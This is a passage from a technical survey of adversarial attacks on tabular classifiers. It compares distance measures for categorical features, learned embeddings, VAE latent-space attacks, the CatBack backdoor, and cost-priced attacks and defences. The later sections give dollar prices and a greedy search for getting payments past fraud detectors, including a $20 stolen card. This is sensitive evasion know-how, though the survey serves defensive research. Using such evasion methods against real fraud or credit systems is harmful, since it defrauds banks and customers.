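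**Greedy search** also works, but it has to account for the length of each switch. With a Hamming budget, every switch has the same weight in the attacker's knapsack problem, but here the weights differ. Suppose the budget is 0.2, one switch of length 0.2 raises the target score by 0.30, and two switches of length 0.1 raise it by 0.20 each. If the effects add up, a search that takes the largest gain first raises the score by 0.30, while one that ranks switches by gain per unit of distance raises it by 0.40.

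**Integer programming** can use the table because the original category is fixed. Let z_b be 1 if the altered record has occupation b and 0 otherwise, with exactly one z_b equal to 1. The distance from nurse is then

Σ d(nurse, b) × z_b

which is linear in the variables, whatever numbers the table contains. If linear constraints can also describe the model, as they can for an ensemble of decision trees, a solver can in principle find the closest misclassified record and prove that no closer one exists. The running time can grow very quickly with the size of the model.

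**Gradient methods** can't use the table directly, because it has no distances for points between nurse and teacher. Gower's 0 or 1 for a category, like the Hamming distance, also gives them no useful gradient. Letting each z_b be a fraction, as the simplex method does, makes the sum above differentiable. Moving a record 30% of the way from nurse to teacher then adds 30% of the distance of a full switch.

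### Counterfactual explanations

Gower's distance is more common in research on counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change to their record would have led to a different decision. Finding one is much like running a minimal-distance attack, except that the person is supposed to make the change in real life, while an attacker only has to change the record.

Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, studied what happens when chance events interfere with such a change. For example, a person told to save a certain amount might end up with 10% less. Their search minimises

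½ × (Gower's distance) + ½ × (share of features changed) + (1 if the model doesn't give the desired decision, otherwise 0)

The second term makes small numeric changes add much more to the distance. For the nurse's four features, a switch of occupation adds 0.25 and a $20,000 raise adds 0.1375. The switch therefore adds 1.8 times as much as the raise, compared with 10 times under Gower's distance alone. With the second term, even a $1 raise adds about 0.125, half as much as a new occupation.

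Virgolin and Fracaros wrote a genetic algorithm called CoGS for this search. It works as follows:

1. Create 1,000 candidate records with random feature values, copying some values from the original.
2. Produce new candidates by swapping values between pairs and randomly altering features.
3. Compare candidates in twos and keep those with the lower loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 100 generations.

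They compared it with four other searches on five datasets of 506 to 2,000 records. The table shows how often each search obtained the desired decision from a random forest.

| Search | Credit risk | Income | House prices | Productivity | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DiCE (genetic) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Growing Spheres (greedy) | 46% | 89% | 100% | 86% | 30% |
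| LORE (genetic, then a decision tree) | 56% | 20% | 68% | 24% | 60% |
| Nelder-Mead (simplex) | 8% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 14% |

DiCE matched CoGS's success rate but usually found more distant records. LORE was so slow that it got less computing time and fewer test cases.

Growing Spheres and Nelder-Mead can't handle categorical features, so Virgolin and Fracaros gave the categories integer codes and rounded the results. The codes may explain some of Growing Spheres' failures, since it always succeeded on the house price dataset, which has only one categorical feature. Nelder-Mead failed on 96% of the records even in that dataset, so the codes can't explain its failures. Virgolin and Fracaros suggest that Nelder-Mead searches well only close to the original record.

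The main experiment applied 100 random perturbations to each counterfactual and measured the cost of getting back to it. The person could always get back if the perturbation affected the features they had been told to change. A perturbation to any other feature could make this impossible, for example if the person had no way to reverse the change.

When the search did not account for such events, the total cost was typically 5 to 10 times the original cost, and over 100 times on the income data. Accounting for them multiplied the initial cost of the counterfactuals by 1 to 7, but usually made the cost of later corrections much lower.

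The figure of over 100, which is for perturbations to features the person had already changed, doesn't fit the stated cost formula. With m features in total, changing one adds at least 1/(2m) to the cost, and correcting it adds at most 1/m if the values stay within their ranges, so the total can be at most 3 times the original cost. The experiment may have left out the term for the share of features changed, since Gower's distance alone can be almost 0 for a small numeric change, which allows very large ratios.

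Some studies use Gower's distance without testing how it handles categories. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses it to check whether language models' explanations of their own decisions propose the smallest possible change. The features are all numeric, binary or ordinal, and the paper converts ordinal levels to ranks, so Gower's distance reduces to an average of scaled numeric differences.

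### Gower's coefficient as an attack budget

No published attack appears to use Gower's coefficient as its budget, although the literature is large enough that one may exist. Although He and colleagues recommended the coefficient for future work, they measured proximity in ℓ2, even on mixed-type data. M-Attack, by Xu and colleagues, uses a Mahalanobis distance and has separate budgets for numeric and categorical features. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* finds that the designs of gradient-free attacks differ more than they overlap, which may be one reason no standard distance has emerged.

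*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent attack on mixed-type data. Its distance weights each feature by the size of its SHAP value, an estimate of how much the feature contributed to the model's prediction. The attack makes random changes until the predicted label flips, narrows the gap between the last unsuccessful record and the first successful one, and then moves features back towards their original values one at a time. The paper reports success rates consistently above 90%.

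The squared distance is Σ wₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)², which still subtracts one encoded category from another. The weights make changes to influential features add more to the distance, although the attack also picks those features most often.

The attack favours new categories whose SHAP values are similar in size to the original's, ignoring the sign. If being a nurse lowered the estimated risk by 0.1 and being a driver raised it by 0.1, the attack would treat the two jobs as neighbours. This could help it find switches that change the prediction, but it would be a strange way to measure how similar the jobs are.

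## Distances in a learned or constructed numeric space

The distances in the previous section come from tables, and a table has no entry for a point between "nurse" and "teacher". Some researchers instead give each category, or each whole record, a position in a numeric space. An attack can then subtract positions, follow gradients and move part of the way from one record to another, as it would with an image. It has to convert the final position back into a valid record.

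### Positions for categories

A list of numbers that represents a category is called an embedding. Suppose the bank's software places the four occupations at these positions:

| Occupation | Position | Distance from nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Teacher | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| Carpenter | (1.2, 0.5) | 1.3 |
| Driver | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 |

Kireev and colleagues write an embedding as a matrix Q with one column per category. Multiplying Q by a one-hot code gives that category's position, so a switch from code a to code b has length ‖Q(b − a)‖. One-hot encoding and label encoding are special cases. The first uses the identity matrix as Q, so every switch has an ℓ2 length of √2. The second uses the single row (1, 2, 3, 4). Other matrices can put nurses closer to teachers than to drivers, but this requires information about the categories, usually from the training data.

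Suppose a gradient step moves the nurse to (0.2, 0.3). The nearest occupation is teacher, so the attack returns a teacher. The step is 0.36 long, but the full distance from nurse to teacher is 0.5, so a budget of 0.4 would allow the step but not the resulting record. As with one-hot repair, the attack needs to check the distance again after converting the point back to an occupation.

In *Non-Uniform Adversarial Perturbations for Discrete Tabular Datasets*, Nandy, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) define the distance between records through embeddings of their discrete features. They argue that a model shouldn't need the same robustness for each feature, because the features stand for meaningful concepts with different vocabularies. They give features different importance and treat the attack as choosing a set, with a yes-or-no decision for each possible member. Their Discrete Non-uniform Approximation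 attack replaces these decisions with a continuous problem that gradient descent can solve approximately. They tested it on two large e-commerce datasets in which one class greatly outnumbers the other.

A short distance between two categories doesn't guarantee that a model treats them alike. Kireev and colleagues trained a neural network's embeddings to resist attacks, but transferring them directly to decision-tree models did little for the trees' robustness. This makes sense because a tree can put a threshold between two positions no matter how close they are.

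### One number per category

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2026) converts each category to a single number based on how common it is. It is a backdoor attack, so the attacker acts before the model is trained, adding a hidden pattern called a trigger to some training records and changing their labels. A model trained on this data tends to return the attacker's chosen class whenever the trigger is present.

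If a category occurs c times and the most common category occurs m times, its code is

r = (m − c) / (m − 1)

The most common category gets 0, and one that occurs only once gets 1. Categories with equal counts would share a code, so the method puts them in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, and adds a small offset to each after the first. The bank's 10,000 past applicants would give these codes:

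| Occupation | Applicants | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 4,000 | 0 |
| Teacher | 4,000 | 0.01 |
| Carpenter | 1,900 | 0.525 |
| Driver | 100 | 0.975 |

To convert back, the attacker rounds to the nearest code in this table.

The conversion lets the attacker apply one perturbation to every record. Adding 0.5 to the occupation code turns nurses and teachers into carpenters. It pushes carpenters past the largest code, so clipping makes them drivers, and drivers stay the same. With one-hot encoding, a change from nurse to teacher made no sense for a carpenter, whereas adding 0.5 to the code can be applied to any record, although it only means "a rarer occupation".

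The codes are weak as a distance because they place equally common occupations close together, however different the jobs are. If 100 applicants were surgeons, making surgeons as rare as drivers, the two codes would be 0.01 apart. The offsets also bring back some of the arbitrariness of label encoding. With three equally common occupations, the distance from the first to the third would be twice the distance from the first to the second, only because the offsets follow alphabetical order.

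Models can still learn from these codes. Tajalli and colleagues trained four kinds of model on three datasets with categorical features, and accuracy with these codes was always within 1.4 percentage points of accuracy with one-hot encoding. In one case it was 4.8 points below accuracy with ordinary integer codes. But a model only needs to tell the categories apart, so good accuracy doesn't show that the distances between them mean anything.

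On census data, with 2% of the training records altered, the attack's trigger worked on 93% to 99.6% of records, depending on the model. The attacker had converted the altered records back to ordinary categories, and the models that learned the trigger used integer codes. These success rates measure how well a model learns the trigger, not how small the change was.

CatBack's objective penalises the distance from the altered record to a record made up of each feature's most common value, rather than directly limiting the size of the change. The most common occupation has code 0, so changing a driver to a nurse lowers the penalty, even though it crosses almost the whole scale. The penalty may help altered records blend in, but it measures rarity. Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge that tabular data has no accepted measure of imperceptibility. They suggest that a good one would combine the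 similarity of individual features with how well the altered record preserves the relationships between them.

### A learned position for the whole record

Mathov and colleagues trained a neural network, f, to convert each record to a position in a numeric space, instead of treating its features separately. The position is a list of 4 numbers for Home Credit loans, 20 for intensive-care patients and 15 for Airbnb listings.

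The training method, triplet loss, compares each record with two others, one with the same outcome and one with a different outcome. It penalises the network unless the record is clearly closer to the one with the same outcome. The version they used picks the hardest cases in each small batch, which are the most distant record with the same outcome and the nearest with a different one. The outcome in the Airbnb data is a price, so they divided prices into groups for this step.

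They then froze this network and trained a single-layer classifier on its output. Together, the two form a surrogate model, which stands in for the model the attacker really wants to fool. The attack tries to lower

(adversarial loss) + ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂

where the first part falls as the surrogate approaches a misclassification and the second is the distance between the original record x and the altered record x′ in the learned space. It works as follows:

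1. Find the editable feature with the largest gradient that the attack hasn't yet chosen, and add it to the chosen features.
2. Adjust all the chosen features to lower the objective.
3. Move each feature to a valid value.
4. Repeat until the surrogate's prediction changes or no editable features remain.

For Airbnb, an attack counted as a success only if it changed the prediction by more than a fixed amount. The table gives the average number of features changed in successful attacks on the surrogate, out of 500 attempts per dataset. It also shows how often the altered records fooled three tree-based models: a decision tree, a random forest and a gradient boosting machine.

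| Dataset | Categorical features changed | Numeric features changed | Success on surrogate | Success on tree models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit | 1.60 | 0.67 | 98.2% | 36–38% |
| Intensive care | 1.80 | 1.64 | 94.4% | 20–27% |
| Airbnb | 4.33 | 0.95 | 99.8% | 14–21% |

In total, the attack changed 2.3 to 5.3 features on average. Mathov and colleagues set no effective limit on the number of changes, since the attack could alter every editable feature (30 for Home Credit, 45 for intensive care and 109 for Airbnb). The counts stayed low because the attack stopped as soon as the prediction changed.

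The attack failed on tree models more than half the time, though Mathov and colleagues call its success rates on them high. They note that tree models are the usual choice for this kind of data. Choosing features by their importance to the tree model, rather than by the surrogate's gradient, raised the success rates to 30–61%, but the attacker then needs to know which features the tree model relies on.

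### Movement along the integer codes

The learned space plays a limited part in this attack. Mathov and colleagues encoded categories as consecutive integers before passing them to the network, and the attack changes those integers rather than positions in the learned space. A gradient for the nurse's occupation therefore points towards higher or lower codes, even if f places an occupation at the other end of the list much closer to nurse. Mathov and colleagues describe the derivative for a nominal feature as "arbitrary at best".

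The numbering does no harm for Boolean features, and most of Airbnb's categorical features are Boolean, recording whether a property has some amenity. It could do more harm on the other two datasets. One could test this directly by shuffling the codes, retraining the network and checking whether the attack finds the same switches.

The distance in the objective has a further problem. The surrogate's classifier is a single layer, so for a yes-or-no outcome its score is w·z + b, where z is the record's position. Changing the prediction requires moving the position by at least

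|w·z + b| / ‖w‖

The penalty therefore directly discourages the movement the attack needs. Training also pulls records with the same outcome together, so the distance partly measures how similar two records' outcomes are. A switch between two very different jobs could then add almost nothing to the penalty, as with the value difference metric.

The network's training used cosine similarity, whereas the attack's penalty uses ℓ2 distance. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two positions, so records at (1, 1) and (3, 3) are identical under cosine similarity even though their ℓ2 distance is 2.83. The two measures would agree on which records are closest if the network scaled every position to the same length.

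The learned space doesn't guarantee a plausible record. Mathov and colleagues define a consistent record as one whose probability, given its true class, exceeds some threshold. This would rule out their example of a person who died before being born. But the attack they implemented only checks that each value is possible by itself. They hoped that the network's gradients would carry enough information about related features to steer the attack away from inconsistent combinations, and left proper evaluation to future work.

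### Attacks on an autoencoder's code

In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He and colleagues perturb records in the learned space itself, using a variational autoencoder (VAE). The VAE's encoder network converts a record to a list of numbers, called its latent code, and its decoder network converts a code back to a record.

The VAE looks up an embedding for each category, then combines these embeddings with the numeric features. Its training objective has three parts. The first rewards accurate reconstruction of the record. The second keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so nearby codes tend to decode to similar records. The third trains a small classifier on the codes, which helps separate the classes.

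Once the VAE is ready, the attack encodes a record as z and looks for a perturbation δ of the code that minimises

λ × max(margin, 0) + ‖δ‖₂²

The margin is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, after decoding z + δ. The attack starts from δ = 0 and takes up to 300 gradient steps. For each categorical feature, the decoder gives every category a probability, and the final record uses the most probable one, so every occupation in the output is valid without a separate repair step.

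He and colleagues compared the attack with FGSM, which changed the records directly with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. The table shows results for a plain neural network and how often the VAE reproduced categories correctly from an unperturbed code.

| Dataset | FGSM: success | FGSM: outliers | VAE attack: success | VAE attack: outliers | Categories reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 16.5% | 98.6% |
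| Phishing | 94.6% | 100% | 98.0% | 17.8% | 95.5% |
| German Credit | 98.7% | 78.0% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% |
| Electricity | 59.6% | 0.0% | 80.2% | 3.0% | 99.9% |
| Covertype | 92.4% | 100% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 100.0% |

On Phishing, the VAE attack succeeded more often than FGSM and produced far fewer outliers. On Adult, it had a much lower outlier rate but only slightly more than half as many successes as FGSM. FGSM was run with only one budget, and a smaller one would probably have produced fewer successes and fewer outliers, so the table can't show which attack does better at the same outlier rate.

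Some of the failures on Adult may come from fixing λ at 1. Suppose the margin is 3 and falls by 2 for each unit that the code moves. With λ = 1, the objective at distance d is 3 − 2d + d², which is lowest at d = 1. The attack would stop there with a margin of 1, short of the decision boundary at d = 1.5. With λ = 2, it would reach the boundary. The original Carlini-Wagner attack avoids this problem by searching for a suitable constant. In a separate test of the settings on Adult, He and colleagues reached a success rate of 67%, with an average latent distance of 0.85.

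They also report an in-distribution success rate, which multiplies the success rate by the share of records that aren't outliers. On Adult, it is 42.6% for the VAE attack and 20.8% for FGSM. The multiplication assumes that successful and failed attacks produce outliers equally often, but a failed attack may barely change a record, in which case most outliers would be successes. If all outliers were successes, the true figure for the VAE attack would be 51.0 − 16.5 = 34.5%. Because 78.2% of FGSM's records were outliers, its true figure can't be above 21.8%, so the VAE attack still does better by this measure.

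DeltaZ, an earlier attack that multiplies the latent code instead of adding to it, did better on Adult than He and colleagues' attack, with an in-distribution success rate of 50.0%. Working in a latent space also doesn't guarantee few outliers. When He and colleagues applied PGD to the latent codes on Adult, it produced outliers 79.4% of the time, about as often as FGSM did on the records. Their own attack probably has a low outlier rate largely because it penalizes ‖δ‖.

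### Small steps and large changes

A short distance between two latent codes doesn't limit how much the record changes. Suppose the decoder gives a nurse's code a probability of 50.1% for nurse and 49.9% for driver. A tiny step can make driver the more likely category and switch the output, while a much longer step elsewhere might not change the occupation. No fixed factor therefore converts latent distance into the number of switched categories.

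The record can change even if the code doesn't move. On German Credit, the VAE reproduced 73.9% of categories correctly, so decoding an unperturbed code gets about three of the 11 categorical features wrong on average. On Adult, it gets only about 0.1 of 8 wrong. A useful control would be to decode each record with δ = 0 and count how many the model already misclassifies, because those misclassifications would come from poor reconstruction and not from the attack.

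He and colleagues write that small latent steps can affect several features at once because the latent code mixes features together. They also write that the VAE naturally limits changes to the most relevant features, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Their results fit the first claim better, since the attack changed an average of 4.66 of the 12 features on the Adult dataset.

Adult has four numeric features in this version, and the decoder only approximates their values. It probably changes all four slightly in nearly every record, which would leave about 0.66 category switches. This could also explain why attempts to reduce the number of changed features had so little effect:

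| Penalty on changes to the record | Success | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 4.66 |
| Smoothed count, weight 1 | 54.0% | 4.88 |
| ℓ1, weight 1 | 29.0% | 4.55 |

Neither penalty can bring the count much below four if the decoder never reproduces a numeric value exactly. He and colleagues also tried undoing unnecessary changes after the attack, but this helped with only one combination of dataset and model. They conclude that most of the changes were essential. Undoing changes may also have rarely helped because the attack stops at the decision boundary, where undoing even a small change can restore the correct prediction.

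An attack could avoid much of this uncertainty by using the latent space only for the search. It could then compute the Hamming or Gower distance between the decoded record and the original, and discard the decoded record if that distance exceeded the budget.

### Dependence on the training data

The positions in a learned space also depend on the records and settings used to train it. On German Credit, the three latent-space attacks that He and colleagues tested had success rates of at most 18.1%, while FGSM and PGD succeeded on 87.8% to 100% of records. He and colleagues attribute the poor latent-space results to the dataset's size, since 1,000 records were too few to train the VAE well. Even in a large dataset, the position of a rare occupation may depend on only a few examples.

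The type of network also affects how accurately categories are reproduced. He and colleagues compared their VAE with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The GAN reproduced only 11.6% of the categories in the Adult dataset correctly, compared with 98.6% for the VAE.

The scale of the space is also partly arbitrary. If the encoder doubled every latent code and the decoder halved it again before use, the decoded records would be the same, but every latent distance would double. Only the term in the training objective that keeps codes near a standard distribution discourages such rescaling, and He and colleagues gave it a weight between 0.0001 and 0.01. A latent budget of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean the same thing for two banks that train their own autoencoders, or even for one bank that retrains.

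### The outlier test

He et al. judge outliers in the same latent space that their attack moves through, by measuring the Mahalanobis distance from the perturbed code, z + δ, to the average code in the training data. This favors their attack over FGSM, because their attack keeps δ small in that space, while FGSM's changes to a record may move its code a long way. The test also can't detect anything that the encoder leaves out of the code. If the encoder gave almost the same code to a normal application and one with an implausible combination of answers, both would pass.

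Testing the decoded record would be more convincing. He et al. (2024) measured deviation from the original input data, and a similar test here would treat both kinds of attack more equally. Testing with a detector that someone else had trained without the VAE would be better still.

The VAE paper's formula for the test also appears to be wrong, because it defines the Mahalanobis distance with a square root but compares it with the full chi-squared critical value. For multivariate normal data, the *squared* distance follows a chi-squared distribution. A test at the 95% level should therefore compare the squared distance with the critical value, or the ordinary distance with the square root of that value, as He and colleagues do in *TabAttackBench*.

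| Latent dimensions | Correct threshold for the distance | Threshold in the VAE paper |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (German Credit, Electricity) | 3.94 | 15.51 |
| 16 (Adult, Phishing, Covertype) | 5.13 | 26.30 |

This could be a misprint that never affected the experiments. But if the code follows the formula, the test is four to five times too lenient, and the true outlier rates could be much higher for every attack. The gap between the VAE attack and FGSM on Adult could then shrink, because FGSM's rate can rise by at most 21.8 percentage points, while the VAE attack's could rise much further.

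Some of the results suggest that the experiments used the lenient threshold. If the codes of genuine records follow a bell-shaped distribution, the correct threshold should mark about 5% of those records as outliers. That would be about 25 of the 500 Electricity records before any attack, yet FGSM's outlier rate on them was 0.0%. This isn't proof, because the codes may not follow that distribution. Testing unaltered records would help settle the question, since an outlier rate near zero would point to the lenient threshold.

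## Pricing changes by what they cost the attacker

In 2022, Kireev and colleagues proposed limiting attacks by what each false answer costs the attacker, in dollars where possible. None of the distances so far takes that cost into account. Measuring it doesn't require subtracting one category from another. A fraudster can find out what it costs to pass off an Android phone as an iPhone, even though it's hard to say how far apart the two are.

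### The case against imperceptibility

Kireev and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who wants to get a $200 payment from an Android phone past a fraud detector. They object to the usual definition, which requires an imperceptible change, for two reasons. First, it is unclear what would count as imperceptible, even for the amount. A change to $201 may qualify, but there is no clear limit. Second, imperceptibility may be irrelevant, since a fraudster who raises the amount to $2,000 and still gets through has stolen ten times as much with an obvious change.

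A better distance measure could answer the first objection but not the second. Where people do review records, Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the attacker's gain by the expected loss from being caught. If a false occupation carried a 2% risk of a $5,000 fine, the gain would fall by $100. This accounts for human attention through the probability of being caught and the resulting loss, instead of through a weight in a norm.

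The altered record also doesn't have to keep its true class. Any feasible, affordable record that gets the wanted decision counts as a threat. This makes sense for payments, since a fraudulent payment stays fraudulent whatever phone it seems to come from. It is less convincing for loans, because an applicant who pays for a real qualification may become more likely to repay, and approving that applicant could be correct.

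Researchers assigned costs to an attacker's changes before they studied adversarial images. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which each change to an email has a cost, and the spammer makes the changes only if fooling the filter is worth more than their total cost. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) looked for the lowest-cost message that a filter would let through. Its cost was a weighted sum of absolute changes in feature values, so it still relied on subtraction. According to Kireev and colleagues, researchers largely abandoned costs for p-norms and other mathematical distances once work on images became popular.

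### Two objectives

Let c(x, x′) be the cost of turning record x into x′. A cost-bounded attacker has a budget ε and looks for a valid record with

f(x′) ≠ y subject to c(x, x′) ≤ ε

This replaces the norm in the usual problem with a price. A utility-bounded attacker also considers the gain g(x′) from a successful attack, and wants a profit of at least τ:

f(x′) ≠ y subject to g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

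If the attack can't change the gain, the second condition limits the cost to g(x) − τ, so each record has its own budget. Suppose evading the detector requires a $20 stolen card. An attacker who only wants to avoid a loss (τ = 0) would buy the card for a $200 payment but not for a $15 one. A cost-bounded attacker with $30 would buy it for both, and lose $5 on the second.

### Price lists

For a categorical feature, the costs form a table with a row for each original category and a column for each new one. Staying put costs nothing, and impossible changes have an infinite price. In their 2023 paper, Kireev and colleagues estimated prices from online shops, darknet markets and the cost of services. Some of their examples are:

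| Change | Price |
|---|---|
| To a yahoo.com email address | $0.12 |
| To an earthlink.net email address | $50 |
| From a paid email service to a free one | $0.10 |
| From a free email service to a paid one | $10 |
| More email addresses on record for a device | $0.10 |
| Fewer email addresses on record for a device | Impossible |

The price of a change can depend on its direction. For example, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* that removing a signature from a malicious file is easier than adding one signed by Microsoft. The earlier proof that a distance between categories must be symmetric doesn't apply to prices, because prices depend on facts about the world.

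Prices can also be non-linear for numeric features. Some people raise their credit score by paying someone with a good score to share credit with them. Kireev and colleagues assumed that each such deal costs $10,000 and closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Raising a score from x to x′ then costs

10,000 × log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′))

dollars. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large. They note that the model is not fully realistic, since agencies don't publish their formulas.

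The 2022 experiments used cruder prices, with a single price for each categorical feature whichever category the attacker chose. Changing the occupation cost $100, whether from nurse to teacher or from nurse to driver. The total cost of categorical changes was therefore a count of the changed features, weighted by price. Different prices for switches within the same feature appeared only in the 2023 paper.

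### A greedy search for value

The attack searches a graph of valid records, as in *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees*. Each edge changes one feature and has a price. Numeric features can take only values on a grid. A coarse grid speeds up the search but may skip the cheapest attack.

Kireev and colleagues call their search Universal Greedy. From the current record, it tries every single-feature change that keeps the total cost within the budget, and takes the one with the highest value of

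(rise in the model's score for the wanted class) / (price of the change)

It repeats this until the model gives the label the attacker wants. The search needs the model's scores but not its gradients, so it also works on decision trees.

Suppose the detector gives the $200 payment a score of 0.20 for "legitimate" and accepts any payment that scores above 0.50. The prices below come from the 2022 paper, but the scores are invented.

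| Step | Possible change | Rise in score | Price | Rise per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Device | 0.04 | $0.10 | 0.40 |
| | Email domain | 0.10 | $0.20 | **0.50** |
| | Card type | 0.25 | $20 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | Device | 0.05 | $0.10 | **0.50** |
| | Card type | 0.24 | $20 | 0.012 |
| 3 | Card type | 0.23 | $20 | **0.0115** |

The search changes the email domain, then the device, then the card. The score rises to 0.30, 0.35 and then 0.58, at a total cost of $20.30 and a profit of $179.70. The 10 cents spent on the device was unnecessary, because changing only the email domain and the card would have raised the score to 0.54. A greedy search that counted changes instead of pricing them would have started with the card.

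Buying cheap changes first usually wastes little money. On IEEECIS, a dataset of card payments, Kireev and colleagues compared the cost of these attacks with the true minimum, found by exhaustive search. The median attack cost the minimum, the average attack cost 1.8 times as much, and a few cost over 100 times as much. This could happen when two cheap changes help only in combination, since the attacker may then buy a $20 card when 30 cents would have been enough.

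### Relaxed prices for adversarial training

This search is too slow to repeat throughout adversarial training, so Kireev and colleagues trained with PGD on one-hot codes and a simplified price for each categorical feature. If h is the original code and h′ the altered one, the price is

(price of the cheapest switch from the original category) × ½‖h − h′‖₁

Half the ℓ1 distance is 1 for any full switch, so under the relaxation every switch costs as much as the cheapest one. If a customer could switch to a yahoo.com address for $0.12 or an earthlink.net address for $50, the relaxed price of both would be $0.12.

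The relaxed price is never above the true one, so every record that a real attacker can afford also fits the relaxed budget. A model that resisted everything within that budget would also resist the real attacker, but training doesn't guarantee this because PGD may miss the worst record. Using the relaxed price also reduces accuracy. An earthlink.net address is good evidence of an honest customer because few fraudsters would pay $50 for one, but training with the relaxed price makes the model give it less weight.

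Invalid codes are also too cheap. PGD doesn't have to keep a feature's entries summing to 1, so it can add a second card type without removing the first. This changes one entry instead of two and costs $10 instead of $20. In the 2022 experiments, where all switches within a feature had the same price, such codes were the only reason categorical changes were underpriced. They matter because a model trained against a $10 attacker has to resist inputs with two card types, even though a real attacker with $10 can buy only what one with $1 can, a new device and a new email domain.

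The simplex method from the 2023 paper rules out such codes and assigns a separate cost to each category an attacker might switch to. Kireev and colleagues attribute the method's better results, both with and without an attack, to this closer match to real costs.

### Attacks on undefended models

The 2022 experiments covered three datasets. Depending on the dataset, the attacker's gain was the follower count of a Twitter account, the amount of a payment or the size of a mortgage loan.

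| Dataset | Task | What the attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | Find bots among 3,400 accounts | 4 numeric features, such as likes per tweet |
| IEEECIS | Find fraud among 600,000 payments | Device ($0.10), email domain ($0.20), card type ($20) |
| HomeCredit | Predict default for 300,000 applicants | 28 of 33 features |

Kireev and colleagues attacked logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network TabNet. The table gives Universal Greedy's success rate, averaged over the three models.

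| Dataset | Lower budget | Higher budget | No loss allowed | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS | 45.3% ($10) | 56.6% ($30) | 56.2% | 68.2% |
| TwitterBot | 80.2% ($1,000) | 85.4% ($10,000) | 21.6% | 87.0% |

The TwitterBot results are the best argument for considering profit. With $1,000 to spend on each account, the attacker fooled the models four times out of five, but only about a fifth of attacks earned back their cost. That conclusion depends on how much a follower is worth, which is hard to know.

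On IEEECIS, the attacker with $10 could spend at most 30 cents, so the 45.3% shows how little money it takes to fool these models. The 68.2% for an attacker with no spending limit is probably an error. Changing all three features costs $20.30, so an attacker with $30 can afford every possible attack, and removing the limit should make no difference. Versions of the search that kept 10 or 100 candidates instead of one reached 56.0% and 56.5% without a limit.

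An attacker could alter nearly every IEEECIS record to fool TabNet, for an average profit of $125. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was only 62% accurate before the attack.

On HomeCredit, the average profit was $400,000 to $600,000. This counts the whole loan as gain, as if the applicant would repay none of it. Changing every feature on the price list except income and outside credit scores costs about $4,340, so the break-even budget for a loan of several hundred thousand dollars allows all of those changes at once, much as a large p-norm budget would.

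Kireev and colleagues also compared their search with an ℓ1 version of PGD that used the same prices. Against TabNet, Universal Greedy succeeded more often and at lower cost, whether PGD ran for 100 or 1,000 steps. They had to build this baseline themselves, so a better gradient attack may exist. They report equivalent results on TwitterBot, where every feature is numeric, so the difference doesn't come only from categorical features.

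### Defences and their price in accuracy

A defender can always remove the features that an attacker can change. Any other defence is worth using only if it gives better accuracy than removing them.

| Dataset | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without changeable features |
|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| IEEECIS | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| HomeCredit | 68.0% | 55.6% |

On TwitterBot, removing them does almost no harm, so Kireev and colleagues tested adversarial training only on the other two datasets. When they trained a model against an attacker with a limited budget, attacks were profitable only for attackers who spent more than that budget. Attackers with far larger budgets still made large profits.

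On IEEECIS, training against an attacker with a $30 budget lowered accuracy so much that removing the three features was the better choice. This is expected, because such an attacker can set all three to any value, so a fully robust model can't use them as evidence.

Utility-bounded training sets the attack budget for each record to the attacker's gain from it minus τ, the attacker's assumed profit margin. This concentrates protection on valuable records. On IEEECIS, attackers succeeded against the trained model only if they accepted a smaller profit than training assumed. On HomeCredit, training with a margin of $1 million reduced the attack success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy, even though only loans above $1 million had any attack budget during training.

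The two defences also differed when the defender misjudged the attacker's aim. Utility-bounded training still helped against attackers with a fixed budget. On HomeCredit, cost-bounded training helped little against attackers who wanted a profit, and with a training budget of $4,000 it raised their profit. This is probably because it treats all loans alike, so the model can become safer on many small loans while staying weak on a few large ones. Kireev and colleagues recommend the utility-bounded defence when the attacker's aim is unknown.

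The 2023 paper extended the defence to decision trees. Transferring a neural network's robust embeddings directly did little for trees, so the method first replaces embeddings that lie close together with their average. If "nurse" and "teacher" then have the same embedding, no tree can split between them. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after an attack, on balanced data where guessing would score 50%.

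| Dataset and budget | Model | Ordinary training | Merged robust embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS, $10 | Random forest | 83.6% → 48.0% | 81.0% → 81.0% |
| | LightGBM | 81.2% → 53.9% | 79.3% → 78.5% |
| Bank account fraud, $1 | Random forest | 72.3% → 42.8% | 65.8% → 65.8% |
| | LightGBM | 74.1% → 49.2% | 68.1% → 67.5% |
| Simulated card payments, $100 | Random forest | 78.0% → 55.2% | 73.4% → 66.7% |
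| | LightGBM | 83.1% → 69.9% | 79.6% → 72.5% |

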